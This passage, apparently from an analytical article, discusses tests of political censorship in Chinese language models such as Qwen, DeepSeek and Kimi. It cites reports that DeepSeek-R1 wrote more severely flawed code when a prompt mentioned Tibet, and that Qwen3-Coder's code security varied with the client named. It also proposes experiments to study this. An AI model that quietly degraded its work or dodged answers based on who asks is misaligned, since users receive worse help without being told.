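| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The subject triggered these answers, whether or not the country was friendly to China. But one of the ten topics was each country's policy on Taiwan, on which Qwen failed 86% of the time and GLM 42%. Without that topic, their English averages would fall to about 6% and 4%. In English, the failures on other subjects therefore come mostly from Kimi and DeepSeek. All four companies work under the same law, so it leaves them considerable freedom in how they train a model.

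The test has other limits. The author asked each question once per language, through OpenRouter, which may pass requests to providers that add their own instructions. A single American model scored the answers. Still, every model gave clear answers about food, education, history and most economic subjects, which suggests that the political training doesn't affect every subject.

Some evidence suggests that political words can affect unrelated tasks. CEIAS cites research by the security firm CrowdStrike in which mentioning politically sensitive subjects, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code by up to 50%. In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported that the security of Qwen3-Coder's code changed with the client named in the prompt. Nobody had replicated Hirundo's finding by 1 November, and the company benefits from it because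 it has released its own modified version of the model.

None of these tests asked for personal advice. CEIAS asked about protests and religious freedom as public affairs, not whether a worker with unpaid wages should join a strike or whether a daughter should tell her parents that she has joined an unregistered church. It does not list labour disputes or sexuality among its topics. The nearest evidence on dilemmas about officials is DeepSeek's stricter ratings of bribery and similar acts in Mandarin, but these rate actions rather than advise a person. On sexuality, Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than American models did, so survey answers show no sign that Chinese regulation has made models more hostile to it. Chinese and American models could still differ in how they advise a gay son about coming out to his parents.

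Political training probably spreads to some advice of this kind, at least in Kimi and DeepSeek and especially in Mandarin, because a question about a strike or a corrupt official contains the subjects and words that trigger official answers. The question about a mother's cancer contains none of these and is much closer to the everyday subjects on which CEIAS found nothing unusual.

Researchers could test this with pairs of dilemmas that differ only in how close they are to politics. In one version, the son learns that a private clinic overcharged his mother and asks whether to complain. In the other, he learns that an official at a public hospital took a bribe to move another patient ahead of her. If Chinese models urged caution only in the second version, and American models gave the same advice in both, regulation would be a plausible cause. Researchers could then compare a Chinese model's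 answers in the company's app with those from its downloaded weights, which would help show whether the caution came from training or from a filter.
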